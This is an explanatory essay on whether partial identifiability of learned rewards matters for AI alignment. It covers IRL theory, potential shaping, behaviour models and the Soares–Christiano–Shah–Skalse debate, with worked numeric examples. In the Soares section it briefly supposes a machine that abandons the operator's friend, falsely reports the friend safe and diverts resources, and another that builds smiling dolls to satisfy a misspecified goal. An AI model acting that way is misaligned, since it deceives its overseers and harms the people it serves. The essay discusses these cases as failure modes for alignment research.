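# Whether partial identifiability of rewards is a serious obstacle for alignment

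## What it means for a reward to be only partly identified

Reward learning methods use machine learning to infer what a person wants from data such as demonstrations of a task, comparisons between two attempts at it, or ratings. They produce a reward function, which scores how good each step an agent takes in an environment is. An AI system can then train on this function instead of one a programmer wrote by hand. Hand-written reward functions tend to go wrong. AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) says it is extremely difficult to write a reward that never favours unwanted behaviour for tasks such as making a robot arm grasp objects safely or keeping a language model polite at all times.

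When a system learns a reward function from data, several reward functions often fit the data equally well, and would still do so if the data were unlimited. The reward is then only partially identifiable, or ambiguous. Researchers disagree about how much this matters for alignment, the effort to build AI systems that do what people want, partly because they use "ambiguity" to mean several different things.

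### Environments, policies and the inverse problem

Most of the theory models the environment as a Markov decision process. At each moment the agent is in some state and picks an action. The dynamics, written τ, give the probability that each action in each state leads to each possible next state. For example, a step forward might always succeed on dry ground but only eight times in ten on ice. After each action the agent receives a reward R(s, a, s′), which may depend on the state s it left, the action a it took and the state s′ it reached.

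Later rewards count for less, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 sets how much less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 1 now, 0.9 one step from now and 0.81 two steps from now. The return is the sum of all rewards, discounted in this way.

A policy is a rule for what the agent does in each state, and it may assign probabilities to actions. An optimal policy has the highest expected return of any policy. Regret is how far another policy's expected return falls below that. If the best policy has an expected return of 10 under the true reward and the chosen one has 7, the regret is 3. A system that has learned a mistaken reward uses it to choose a policy, but the loss to the person it works for depends on the true reward.

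Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for a good policy. IRL needs a behaviour model, which is an assumption about how a person's reward function produces their actions. The simplest model assumes that people act optimally. Another allows for mistakes by assuming that people are Boltzmann-rational, which means that they choose each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)) and so choose better actions more often. Here Q(s, a) is the expected return of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and β sets how strongly the person favours better actions. With β = 1, a person is about nine times as likely to choose one action over another if its Q-value is 2.2 higher.

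The closely related maximum causal entropy model describes a person who maximises return plus a bonus for keeping choices random. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) defends it as a rough picture of limited rationality. Its example is a traveller who takes a direct train over a slightly faster route with connections, because the harm from missing a connection would outweigh the benefit of the extra speed.

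### The reward that explains everything

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, used the optimal-behaviour model and found that any observed policy is optimal under a large set of reward functions. They called this problem degeneracy. The simplest example is the reward function that is zero everywhere. It gives every policy an expected return of 0, so every policy is optimal, and anything a person does is consistent with the person caring about nothing.

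The same thing follows from their theorem on which rewards fit. In the form that Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate, with a reward that depends only on the state, a policy π is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

P_π and P_a are tables of transition probabilities under the policy and under action a, and (I − γP_π)⁻¹R lists the expected return of following the policy from each state. The inequality therefore means that taking action a once and then returning to the policy never gives a higher expected return. If R = 0, every line becomes 0 ≥ 0, so the zero reward satisfies the inequality. Amin and Singh add that a learner cannot rule out the zero reward by watching the same person in more environments, because it is consistent with the person's behavior in all of them.

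Behaviour can still carry information about rewards. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2021) object in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the constant-reward example has given people the impression that it never does, although the example fails under maximum-entropy models. Under the Boltzmann-rational model, a person whose reward was always zero would choose between two actions at even odds, so if they pick the left one nine times in ten over a long run of choices, the zero reward is ruled out. The amount of ambiguity depends on the behaviour model. A model that allows for mistakes can leave less ambiguity than a model of perfect choice, because how often a person makes each mistake is evidence of how much reward it loses them.

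### Potential shaping

Other changes to a reward are harder to detect. Potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, credits the agent for entering a state and debits it for leaving. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, the potential, to each state, with zero for states where the process ends. The new reward is

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

In a two-step corridor with γ = 0.9, the step from the start to the middle has a reward of 0 and the step from the middle to the end has a reward of 1, so the return is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. We then give the middle state a potential of 5 and the start and end potentials of 0.

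| Step | Original payment | Change | New payment | Discounted to the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start to middle | 0 | + 0.9 × 5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Middle to end | 1 | − 5 | −4 | −3.6 |

The new return is 4.5 − 3.6 = 0.9, as before. The new reward subtracts 5 whichever way the agent leaves the middle of the corridor, so the agent makes the same choice there under either reward. For example, if a side exit originally gave 0.5 and the main exit gave 1, they now give −4.5 and −4, and the side exit is still worse by 0.5. Someone who looked at each new reward separately would wrongly conclude that the agent likes the middle of the corridor and dislikes the end.

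The same cancellation happens along any path. Shaping adds γ times a state's potential when the agent enters it and subtracts the full potential when the agent leaves, one step later. The factor γ makes up for the extra step of discounting, so the two terms cancel and only the potential of the first state remains. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that shaping lowers the return of every complete path by Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the path's first state. If the potential at the start of the corridor were 2, every policy would lose 2 and the ranking of policies would not change.

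Adding the same constant to every reward is a special case of potential shaping when the process never ends. With γ = 0.9, a potential of −10 in every state adds 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1 to the reward at each step. If the process can end, adding the constant can change which behavior is optimal, because an agent that receives an extra 1 at every step has a reason to delay the ending.

Multiplying all rewards by a positive number also leaves optimal behaviour unchanged. Amin and Singh compare this to quoting a sum in dollars or in cents. For example, subtracting 1 from the rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) for four states and dividing by 3 gives (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1), and an optimal agent would act the same under both. A Boltzmann-rational person with the same β would act differently, because such a person chooses the best option more often when the differences in value are larger. A learner that knows β can therefore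 recover the scale of the rewards, while one that does not can recover only the product of β and the scale.

### Successor-state redistribution

An action with an uncertain outcome leaves room for another change, which Skalse and colleagues call S′-redistribution. It moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while the expected reward of that action stays the same. Formally, R₂ is a successor-state redistribution of R₁ under the dynamics τ if, for every state s and action a,

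Σ τ(s′ | s, a) R₁(s, a, s′) = Σ τ(s′ | s, a) R₂(s, a, s′),

where both sums run over all next states s′. An agent that maximises expected return weighs an action by this average alone, so it has no reason to treat the two rewards differently. Outcomes with probability zero drop out of the sums altogether, and the reward on them can take any value.

Unlike the formula for potential shaping, this formula contains τ, so two rewards that agree on average under one set of dynamics may disagree under another. This matters once a system leaves the environment in which it learned. The issue is hidden in many papers because they let the reward depend only on the state and the action. Skalse and Abate point out that one can always average a reward over outcomes to get this simpler form, but the two versions are equivalent only under the dynamics used in the averaging.

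Skalse and colleagues show that when a person is Boltzmann-rational and the learner knows their policy completely, the only remaining ambiguity in the reward comes from potential shaping, successor-state redistribution, or a combination of the two. The ambiguity is the same under the maximum causal entropy model.

### When a use tolerates the ambiguity

Skalse and colleagues give a test for whether ambiguity between rewards is a problem, which a list of indistinguishable rewards can't settle by itself. The test treats both the data and the intended use as functions of the reward. Let f be the function that turns a reward into data. For demonstrations, f(R) is the policy that a person with reward R would follow. For comparisons, it is the ordering of paths that the person would report. Let g be the function that turns a reward into whatever the learner's user wants from it, such as an optimal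 policy in a given environment.

The true reward is R\*. The learner sees f(R\*) and, with unlimited data, settles on some reward R′ with f(R′) = f(R\*). Nothing in the data favours one such R′ over another. The use tolerates the ambiguity exactly when, for all pairs of rewards,

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

If all the rewards that produce the same data also lead to the same result, it does not matter which of them the learner picks. This condition fails if even one pair of rewards produces the same data but leads to different results.

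A choice of drinks shows how the answer depends on g, even when the data are the same. Suppose the learner knows only that a person takes coffee when coffee, tea and juice are all on offer. This fits a reward of 3 for coffee, 2 for tea and 1 for juice, but it also fits a reward with the values for tea and juice swapped. If the learner has to bring the best drink when all three are available, both rewards lead to coffee and the ambiguity is harmless. If the coffee has run out, the first reward leads to tea and the second to juice. If the first reward is the true one and the learner uses the second, the person gets juice, worth 1, when tea, worth 2, was available, so the regret is 1.

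Whether a data source is too ambiguous therefore depends on what it is used for. Skalse and Abate distinguish two uses of IRL. An engineer who wants a machine to imitate a demonstrator can accept an inferred reward that misdescribes the demonstrator's motives, as long as it helps the imitation, but someone who wants to know what a person actually cares about cannot accept that. The most demanding use would be to recover the reward function's exact values, and no set of demonstrations is enough for that under the standard behaviour models.

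The framework also implies that ambiguity carries through each stage of a pipeline, so anything computed from an object is at least as ambiguous about the reward as the object itself. If a full table of action values is too ambiguous for some purpose, then so are a policy computed from that table and demonstrations sampled from the policy, and no later algorithm can recover the missing information.

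The test has limits. It gives only a yes or a no, so it doesn't distinguish a failure that leads to a slightly worse drink from one that wrecks a factory. Skalse and Abate therefore add a measure of the ambiguity's size, which is the largest distance between two rewards that the data cannot separate, given a suitable distance between reward functions. The test also assumes the learner may choose the worst reward that fits the data, although a real algorithm may have biases that lead it to a better one. Finally, it assumes that f, the learner's model of how people produce data, is correct. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that human demonstrations are rarely perfectly optimal or Boltzmann-rational.

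### Where the ambiguity comes from

The examples so far have assumed that the learner has a correct behaviour model and fully knows the person's policy in the environment at hand. Even then, the reward remains ambiguous. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study maximum causal entropy agents whose rewards depend on state and action. With ten states and four actions, the reward function consists of 40 numbers. The policy supplies only 30, because the four action probabilities in each state must add up to one, leaving three independent. Ten numbers remain free, one per state, and Cao and colleagues prove that these are the values of the states. For any choice of values, exactly one reward function produces both those values and the observed policy. Behaviour therefore does not separate what a person enjoys now from what the person expects to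 enjoy later. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to much more general state and action spaces, and again finds that, for fixed dynamics, the only reward changes that behaviour cannot reveal are potential shaping and changes where the policy never goes.

Some rewards in such a set are equivalent in every environment, while others are equivalent only in the one where the learner watched. Amin and Singh treat differences in scale or by an added constant as superficial differences in representation. They call the remaining ambiguity experimental, because observing behavior in another, well-chosen environment can remove it. In the drinks example, observing a day without coffee would be enough to remove it.

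The reward is also ambiguous when the demonstrations never reach some states, because they reveal the person's policy only where the person went. Suppose there is a door at the start of the corridor, and behind it a room with a lever. The person always walks down the corridor, for a return of 0.9, and never opens the door. Perhaps pulling the lever gives a reward of −100 and leaving the room gives 0. Or perhaps pulling it gives 100 but going through the door gives −90, so that the detour returns −90 + 0.9 × 100 = 0. An optimal person could ignore the door under either reward, but a machine in the room would leave the lever alone under the first and pull it under the second. Skalse and colleagues show that this is typical of optimal demonstrators. The reward in unvisited states is effectively unconstrained, except that the rewards for the steps leading there may have to be low enough to explain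 why the person stayed away. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator tries every action occasionally, so given unlimited time it visits every reachable state.

The learner may also not know how the person decides. A man who lights a cigarette may want to smoke, or may want to stop and lack the self-control. A person's planner is the process, biases included, that turns their reward function into actions. Different pairs of planner and reward can produce the same behaviour in every state, visited or not. Skalse and Abate report that Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) derived several impossibility theorems for learning both from behaviour alone. This problem differs from misspecification, in which the learner commits to a false model of the planner and can be confident in the wrong reward even when very little ambiguity remains.

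Partial identifiability is different from a shortage of data. Cao and colleagues distinguish estimating the policy, a statistical problem that longer observation solves, from inferring the reward from the policy, which stays ambiguous even when the policy is known exactly. For example, if a learner has seen ten choices and nine went left, the standard error is about 9.5 percentage points, so the true frequency could easily be 80 per cent. After a thousand choices at the same rate, the standard error is below one percentage point. Longer observation will resolve the case of the lever behind the door if the person opens the door once a year, but not if the person never opens it.

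*Offline Inverse RL* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli) describes a recent line of work that estimates the feasible set, meaning all reward functions that fit the data under the assumed behaviour model, rather than a single reward function. This postpones the choice among them, but the choice still has to be made if a system must eventually act on one of them.

Proofs show that the feasible set usually contains more than one reward, and the dispute is about the consequences. One question is whether, in the uses that builders of AI systems have in mind, rewards that fit the data equally well lead to different actions and a serious loss of true reward. Another is whether, when learned rewards do go wrong, the main cause is ambiguity or the learner's incorrect model of how people choose.

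## How an ill-posed inference problem became an alignment argument

Reward ambiguity first appeared as a technical difficulty in fitting rewards to behaviour. By 2018 it was part of a case against building powerful AI systems that learn their goals by watching people. The early papers were about different reward functions that lead the same kind of agent to behave in the same way, but the later essays were about not knowing what kind of agent a person is.

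### Breaking ties between rewards

*Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (Russell, 1998), a three-page paper for a learning theory conference, raised the problem of inferring a reward function from behaviour. Cao and colleagues credit Russell with observing that the problem is ill-posed (it has no unique answer), even for a learner with perfect information about optimal behaviour. A reward function was considered useful because it should still apply when conditions change. For example, a driver's steering habits may be wrong on ice, but the driver still wants to stay on the road.

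Two years later Ng and Russell had to deal with degeneracy, since an algorithm could return the all-zero reward and be formally correct. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* they therefore added rules for choosing one reward from the many that fit. One rule prefers rewards under which the observed action beats the next-best action by a wide margin. The other prefers simple rewards, with small numbers and zeros in most states. Together they tell the learner to maximise

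Σₛ [Q(s, observed action) − Q(s, best other action)] − λ Σₛ |R(s)|,

where λ sets how much simplicity counts. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) point out that the rewards also need a cap. Without one, the learner could widen the margin for ever by doubling every number.

These rules produce an answer, but the person's behaviour gives no reason to prefer it to other rewards that fit. Suppose someone picks coffee over tea in a one-off choice, and the cap keeps rewards between −1 and 1. With λ = 0, the margin rule gives coffee 1 and tea −1, but the person may be nearly indifferent, with true rewards of 1 and 0.9. Both versions lead to coffee, so the mistake is harmless until getting coffee requires a walk that lowers its reward by 0.5. The true values are then 0.5 for coffee and 0.9 for tea, but the learner still fetches coffee, for a regret of 0.4. The simplicity rule doesn't help,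 because the learned reward scores 2 − 2λ, which keeps it the best choice while λ is below 1, and above 1 the zero reward wins again.

Later methods handled ties between candidate rewards differently. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* names maximum-entropy and Bayesian IRL as two methods that built on the original framework. Bayesian IRL assigns a probability to each candidate reward instead of choosing one.

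Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, largely avoided the problem. They could drive competently but did not believe they could write down a reward function for driving well, so they wanted a machine to learn the task from an expert. They guaranteed performance close to the expert's, measured by the expert's own unknown reward, and warned that their algorithm might never recover that reward. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes what they called a reward function as a classifier that told the expert apart from the machine's attempts so far. Ambiguity about the reward did not threaten their guarantee, but the guarantee covered only matching an expert in the environment where the expert worked. The writers who turned to safety had more powerful machines in mind.

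### Soares and the dimensions missing from the data

Nate Soares wrote *The Value Learning Problem* (2015) for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), it was the last of six papers that set out the institute's research agenda. Soares imagined a superintelligent machine that learns to rate possible outcomes from examples that people have labelled, and acts to bring about the outcome it rates highest.

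Soares took the central step of his argument from a remark Russell made in 2014. If an objective depends on only some of the variables in a problem, a system that optimises it will often push the others to extreme values, and people may care about those variables. Soares's example is a machine trained on data in which happy people are rated highly and suffering people poorly. The machine then builds mechanical figures that imitate happiness.

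Suppose one rule counts smiling human shapes, and another counts only those that have minds. The two agree on every labelled example because all the shapes in the data are real people, so the data don't determine which rule is right. If the machine can produce either ten happy people or a thousand smiling dolls, the first rule scores the people at 10 and the dolls at 1,000, while the second scores them at 10 and 0. If the second rule is right but the machine learned the first, it builds the dolls and produces nothing of value.

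Ordinary testing might miss this. Soares retells a machine-learning parable about a classifier that seemed to recognise tanks hidden in woods. It did well on held-out pictures but badly on new ones. The original pictures with tanks were taken on a cloudy day and those without on a sunny day, so the classifier had learned to detect brightness. The held-out pictures had the same flaw as the training set, so testing on them didn't reveal the problem. Soares expected that designers who forget a dimension of value in training would forget it in testing too.

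His remedy was ambiguity identification, in which the system would look for dimensions that might matter but on which its data give little information, and ask its operators about them. Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions* compares this to a person who looks at the tank pictures and asks which distinction was meant. Ambiguity identification resembles the familiar computer science problem of learning to classify cases with as few questions to an oracle as possible, but the article says the two are probably not the same.

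One difficulty is knowing what to ask first. Soares pictured a system that spends a week asking about wind patterns and another asking about differences in elevation, and asks whether brains are necessary only long after the programmers have lost interest. A system with a good model of people might already be able to work out that they care more about brains than wind, so he also considered IRL as a way to extract preferences from such a model. He found existing versions too narrow, partly because they defined preferences over what a person observes. A machine could abandon the operator's friend in a dangerous place, report that the friend was safe, and use the resources it saved to benefit the operator. The operator might prefer everything he then observed, but would be horrified by the truth. Asking questions is also an imperfect way to learn preferences, because every question affects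 the person who answers it.

Taylor (2016) made "inductive ambiguity identification" the first topic of a later MIRI agenda. By then the worry had shifted from an uninformative reward to a machine that ruins something absent from its data.

Soares relied on thought experiments and a parable, so his paper doesn't estimate how often learned goals fail in this way. The ambiguity he describes also differs from degeneracy, because a single doll labelled as worthless would separate the two rules, while no number of demonstrations from the same environment can separate a reward from its potential-shaped versions. The closest case in IRL theory is the room with the lever, which the demonstrator never enters. The argument applies only if the data leave out some outcomes that the machine can reach. A better tie-breaking rule would not make up for the missing label unless it happened to favour minds.

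### Christiano's easy goal inference problem

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano supposed that the learner has unlimited computing power and complete data on a person's behavior, in the form of a table of what the person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to find "any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation" to what the person wants. Christiano called this the easy goal inference problem and considered it wide open. He thought it was still very hard even for a person making simple decisions in a toy universe.

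Christiano started from what the inferred goal is for. If an AI only has to do as well as an expert, a more accurate model of the expert is always better. But a perfectly accurate model reproduces the expert's mistakes too, so it does no better than the expert. To do better than people, the AI must know which parts of their behaviour to keep and which to discard, and it learns this from a model of their errors. He therefore called the error model "the main affair".

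Researchers then used simple error models. Some added random noise to the observations, and others assumed something like Boltzmann-rational choice. Christiano accepted that this works in narrow domains where people are roughly rational, such as driving from one point to another, but doubted that it would work for designing a city or running a company. He also saw no way to train a better error model in the usual manner, because predictive accuracy does not separate the good part of a decision from the bad part. A principled answer to what the human brain is optimising would most likely be reproductive success, which nobody wants an AI to pursue on their behalf.

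The ambiguity in inferring rewards from behavior became an alignment concern when the goal shifted from predicting people's choices to helping them. Suppose a man smokes a cigarette on nine evenings out of ten. If he is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, odds of nine to one mean that smoking is worth about 2.2 more to him than abstaining. But if a craving adds 4 to how attractive smoking looks at the moment of choice, without making it any better for him, the true difference is 2.2 − 4 = −1.8, and he would be better off abstaining. Both accounts predict the same behavior, but an assistant that fetches his cigarettes helps him under the first and leaves him 1.8 worse off each time under the second.

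Potential shaping does not contribute to this, because it would leave the difference at 2.2 under the first account and at −1.8 under the second. Christiano's wording even allows for the ambiguity that shaping creates, since "any reasonable representation" lets the learner return any equivalent reward. Resolving every question about equivalent rewards would not help solve his problem.

The results are therefore poor substitutes for each other. The theorem on which rewards remain possible given a Boltzmann-rational person's policy assumes a known behaviour model, so it does not answer Christiano's argument. The size of the feasible set under a known model is not evidence for his pessimism either, because many of the rewards in that set may make the same actions optimal.

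Christiano still thought goal inference was a particularly promising approach to AI safety, because people could build and test such systems straight away, but he wanted those working on it to pay more attention to mistakes. His argument assumes that "what the person wants" has an answer, though he thought cognitive scientists were more likely to say that the question was not well defined.

### The case against ambitious value learning

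In 2016, Cooperative IRL recast reward inference as a game between a person who knows the reward and a machine that does not, so that the machine could reduce the ambiguity by interacting with the person. In 2018, Armstrong and Mindermann formalized Christiano's worry mathematically and proved, among other results, that a preference for simple explanations does not separate a person's planner from their reward.

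Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, combined these ideas in a series of posts between November 2018 and February 2019. Their target was ambitious value learning, which means using human behaviour to infer a utility function that scores whole histories of the world and would be safe for a powerful AI to maximise. Shah's *What is ambitious value learning?* (2018) assumes unlimited computing power and data. The learner may even put a person in any simulated environment, with false memories of the life that led there, and watch what they do. These assumptions set aside practical problems, such as distribution shift or acting on a utility function before the learner has finished learning it, so any objection that still holds is one of principle.

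The first part of the series, *Value Learning*, continues with Christiano's essay, a post called "Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…" and two posts on misspecification. None of its six posts is about equivalent reward functions. In his note on Christiano's essay, Shah took the lesson to be that we need to understand how humans are biased, which seemed to him very hard even with infinite data.

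Readers could still conflate the two problems. One commenter on the opening post objected that "there are many many goals consistent with the actions you see", which describes Ng and Russell's degeneracy and unknown biases equally well. Shah replied that the next four posts, which are about human error and misspecification, made essentially the same points.

Another commenter proposed a solution in which the AI would first learn how a person wants their life to go while they work out their values, and then learn the full utility function only from lives that go that way. Shah replied that this has its own error model, in which people may be wrong about anything except how they want their lives to go. He thought this model was better than most and possibly good enough, but that it could still be false. For example, people say they want freedom from manipulation, when they might be better off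 letting the AI argue with them about what they care about. The commenter agreed that he was almost certainly mistaken about how he wanted his own life to go.

Shah wrote that ambitious value learning was difficult and probably the wrong goal. But he allowed that a utility function inferred from a slightly wrong error model might be close enough to the true one to produce a great future, and he did not claim that the approach was bound to end badly.

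### Skalse's return to theorems

Joar Skalse's *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* (2025) took up the question again, starting from a reason much like Christiano's for wanting a reward at all. A chess program that imitates strong players may become slightly better than they are, but a program needs a reward to maximise if it is to invent new strategies and outclass them. IRL is an attractive source of rewards because it learns from unlabelled behaviour, which is far more plentiful than human ratings.

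Skalse separated two problems that the earlier debate had conflated, as Skalse and Abate had done in 2024. One is ambiguity, where Skalse asked whether a learning method that runs forever ends up with a good enough reward. Answering this requires a measure of how far apart two rewards are, and comparing their numbers directly does not work. In a choice between two options, the first option is best under both (1, 0) and (1000, 0), although the numbers are far apart, while the best option changes between (0.001, 0) and (0, 0.001), although the numbers are almost identical.

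The other problem is misspecification. Skalse accepted that no model of human behaviour will be exactly right, since a complete account of how preferences produce behaviour would amount to knowing how to build a generally intelligent machine. Christiano had asked for a good model of human error, and Skalse asked how much a moderately bad one would distort the inferred reward. For example, the learner might assume that people discount the future at a constant rate when they actually discount it hyperbolically, giving extra weight to the near future. Skalse thinks IRL may be a feasible way to learn what people want if the error in the inferred reward stays in proportion to the error in the model, but if small errors in the model can produce large errors in the reward, Skalse's advice is probably to give up on IRL.

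## The view that ambiguity is harmless when it does not change behaviour

Skalse and colleagues worked out which rewards are consistent with various kinds of data, and in 2025 Skalse wrote that for practical purposes the remaining ambiguity is "really not very problematic". Infinitely many rewards may fit the data, but for most of the data sources in the theory, the same actions are best under all of them. That is enough for someone who wants a machine to act well.

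### What each kind of data leaves open

Optimal demonstrators reveal the least. Skalse and colleagues prove that a learner who knows an optimal person's choices in every state can narrow the reward down to those under which the same actions are optimal, and no further. Formally, R₂ fits the choices of a person with reward R₁ exactly when some function Ψ, which assigns a number to each state, satisfies

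Σ τ(s′ | s, a) [R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state s and action a, with equality for the actions that are optimal under R₁ and for no others. Ψ(s) is the highest expected return available from s under the new reward. Optimal actions must reach it and all other actions must fall short, but the condition puts no limit on how far short. If a person always takes coffee when tea and juice are also on offer, the rewards (3, 2, 1) for the three drinks fit, and so do (3, −50, 2.9).

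The theorem assumes that a person with several equally good actions takes each of them sometimes. Suppose coffee and tea are equally good but the person only ever takes coffee. A learner that relies on the assumption will wrongly infer that tea is worse and always bring coffee. Skalse and colleagues consider this mistake mild because the person is no worse off. Without the assumption, the learner would have to accept that actions the person never takes may be just as good, and the all-zero reward would again fit the person's behaviour.

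A Boltzmann-rational person reveals more, leaving only potential shaping and successor-state redistribution open, because the odds of each mistake depend on its cost:

log [π(a | s) / π(b | s)] = β [Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)].

With β = 1 and rewards of 3, 2 and 1, the person takes coffee about 67 per cent of the time, tea 24 per cent and juice 9 per cent. Swapping the rewards for tea and juice would swap their percentages, so after enough observations the learner knows to bring tea when the coffee runs out. Mistakes that don't depend on the reward don't reveal this preference. If a person takes coffee nine times in ten and otherwise picks one of the three drinks at random, they take tea and juice equally often however much they prefer tea.

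People can also compare two paths, such as two recordings of a robot attempting a task. The usual model assumes that their choices are noisy in the same way, so they prefer the first path with probability exp(βG₁) / (exp(βG₁) + exp(βG₂)), where G₁ and G₂ are the returns. If they compare only complete paths, potential shaping does not affect these probabilities as long as every starting state has the same potential, because it then changes every return by the same amount.

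Comparisons of partial paths can reveal shaping. In the two-step corridor described earlier, shaping raised the first step's reward from 0 to 4.5. With β = 1, a person choosing between this step and doing nothing would take the step half the time under the original reward and about 99 per cent of the time under the shaped one. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons of partial paths determine the reward of every step that the environment allows. Their proof relies on the rather odd comparison of a single step with an empty path.

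| Unlimited data | Changes to the reward that stay hidden | What the learner can recover |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal choices in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal | The optimal policies |
| Boltzmann-rational choices in every state | Potential shaping and successor-state redistribution | The ranking of all policies |
| Noisy comparisons of complete paths | Shaping with equal potentials at the start; any change on unreachable steps | The ranking of all policies |
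| Noisy comparisons of partial paths | Any change on impossible steps | The ranking of all policies |
| Noiseless comparisons of partial paths | Positive scaling, any change on impossible steps and, in some environments, much more | In some environments, not even the optimal policies |

Combining data sources can reduce the ambiguity further. Potential shaping changes a full table of Q-values but successor-state redistribution does not, while redistribution changes the exact returns of complete paths but some potential shaping does not. Skalse and colleagues prove that when each of two sources rules out rewards that the other allows, as here, the two together always leave less ambiguity than either alone. However, within a single environment, most of the sources they study leave similar ambiguities.

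### When two rewards rank all policies alike

A reward that only identifies the optimal policy is enough only if training can find that policy. Skalse and colleagues point out that practical training methods often produce a suboptimal policy, so it may be wise to learn a reward that also ranks the other policies correctly.

For example, suppose a robot's training produces two imperfect policies. The first brings coffee half the time and tea half the time, and the second brings coffee 60 per cent of the time and juice 40 per cent. If the true rewards are 3 for coffee, 2 for tea and 1 for juice, the first policy is worth 2.5 and the second 2.2. If the learner has swapped the rewards for tea and juice, they appear to be worth 2.0 and 2.6, and the robot's owner keeps the worse policy.

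When an environment has finitely many states and actions and every state is reachable, two rewards rank all policies alike if and only if they differ by some combination of potential shaping, successor-state redistribution and positive scaling, as Skalse and Abate (2022) proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. These changes are clearly safe, because they only rescale all expected returns or shift them by the same amount.

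No other change is safe, though this is less obvious. A policy's expected return is the sum, over all possible steps, of each step's reward times how often the policy takes that step, with later visits discounted. Two rewards therefore give two weighted sums of the same frequencies. Because policies can be mixed in any proportion, the two sums can rank all policies the same way only if one sum is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant.

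Shaping and redistribution are exactly the changes that add the same constant to every policy's return. In the earlier example with ten states, shaping accounts for the ten numbers that behaviour did not determine.

The only reward changes that leave a Boltzmann-rational person's behaviour the same are two of these three safe changes, so the behaviour reveals the full ranking. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) draws this conclusion for any learning algorithm that uses the Boltzmann-rational or maximum causal entropy model, provided the model is correct. Under either model, any two rewards that fit the behaviour have a distance of zero on Skalse and Abate's measure. For optimal demonstrators, the largest such distance is greater than zero in all but the simplest environments, and Skalse and Abate expect it to be quite large.

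The ambiguity can even be useful. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) describes a method that searches the potential-shaped versions of a learned reward for one that people can understand more easily. Switching to that version loses nothing, because all the versions rank policies the same way.

Skalse's conclusion depends on three assumptions. The machine must act in the environment where the learner observed the person, with the same dynamics and discount rate. The data must be unlimited, and the behaviour model must be correct. Skalse considers the last assumption extremely unrealistic. Skalse and Abate also call the ambiguity of the two noisy models "unproblematic", and they give the same warning.

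The assumption of unlimited data matters because informative mistakes can be very rare. With β = 1, a person choosing between two options whose values differ by 8 takes the worse one about once in 3,000 choices. A learner that sees a few hundred such choices will probably see no mistakes, and will learn little more than it would from someone who always chose the better option. The reassuring result therefore applies mainly to close decisions, where errors are frequent but each one loses little value.

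### Acting well without knowing the reward

Abbeel and Ng's method shows how a machine can do well without settling which reward is right. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of each state, R(s) = w · φ(s). In driving, the features might record progress along the road and near misses. Let μ(π) be the list of expected discounted totals of these features under policy π. The expected return is then w · μ(π), and for any weights w,

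|w · μ(π) − w · μ(expert)| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π) − μ(expert)‖,

where the double bars denote length. If the weights have length at most 1 and the machine's feature totals are within ε of the expert's, its expected return is within ε of the expert's too, whatever the weights are.

Suppose the expert's totals are 8 for progress and 0.5 for near misses, and the machine's are 7.97 and 0.54. The distance between them is √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05. If progress has a weight of 1 and near misses have a weight of 0, the machine's return is 0.03 lower than the expert's. If the weights are 0.6 and −0.8, the expert's return is 4.4 and the machine's is 4.35, a loss of 0.05. No other weights whose vector has length at most 1 give a larger loss, so the machine can perform nearly as well as the expert without working out how much the expert values safety compared with speed.

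The inequality works in both directions, so the machine cannot beat the expert by more than ε either. This is enough for imitation but not for Christiano's aim of doing better than people. The guarantee also covers only rewards built from the listed features. If passengers care about harsh braking and nobody listed it, the machine could match the expert on progress and near misses while braking much harder.

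Language models are the second case. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually starts by fitting a reward model, a network that scores answers, to people's comparisons between pairs of answers. It then trains the language model to score well without drifting too far from its starting behaviour. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov et al., 2023) showed that developers can skip the separate reward model.

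They treat two rewards as equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt x and not on the answer y, so that r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + f(x). In the standard comparison model, the probability that a person prefers one answer to another depends on the difference between their rewards, and f(x) cancels. It also cancels in the policy that RLHF aims for,

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/α) / Z(x).

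Here π₀ is the starting model, α sets how strongly training penalises drift from it, and Z(x) makes the probabilities of all answers add up to one. Adding f(x) to the reward multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(f(x)/α).

For example, if two answers to a prompt have rewards of 2 and 1, people prefer the first about 73 per cent of the time. If the starting model gives only these two answers, equally often, and α = 1, the trained model also gives the first about 73 per cent of the time. With rewards of 12 and 11, both figures stay the same.

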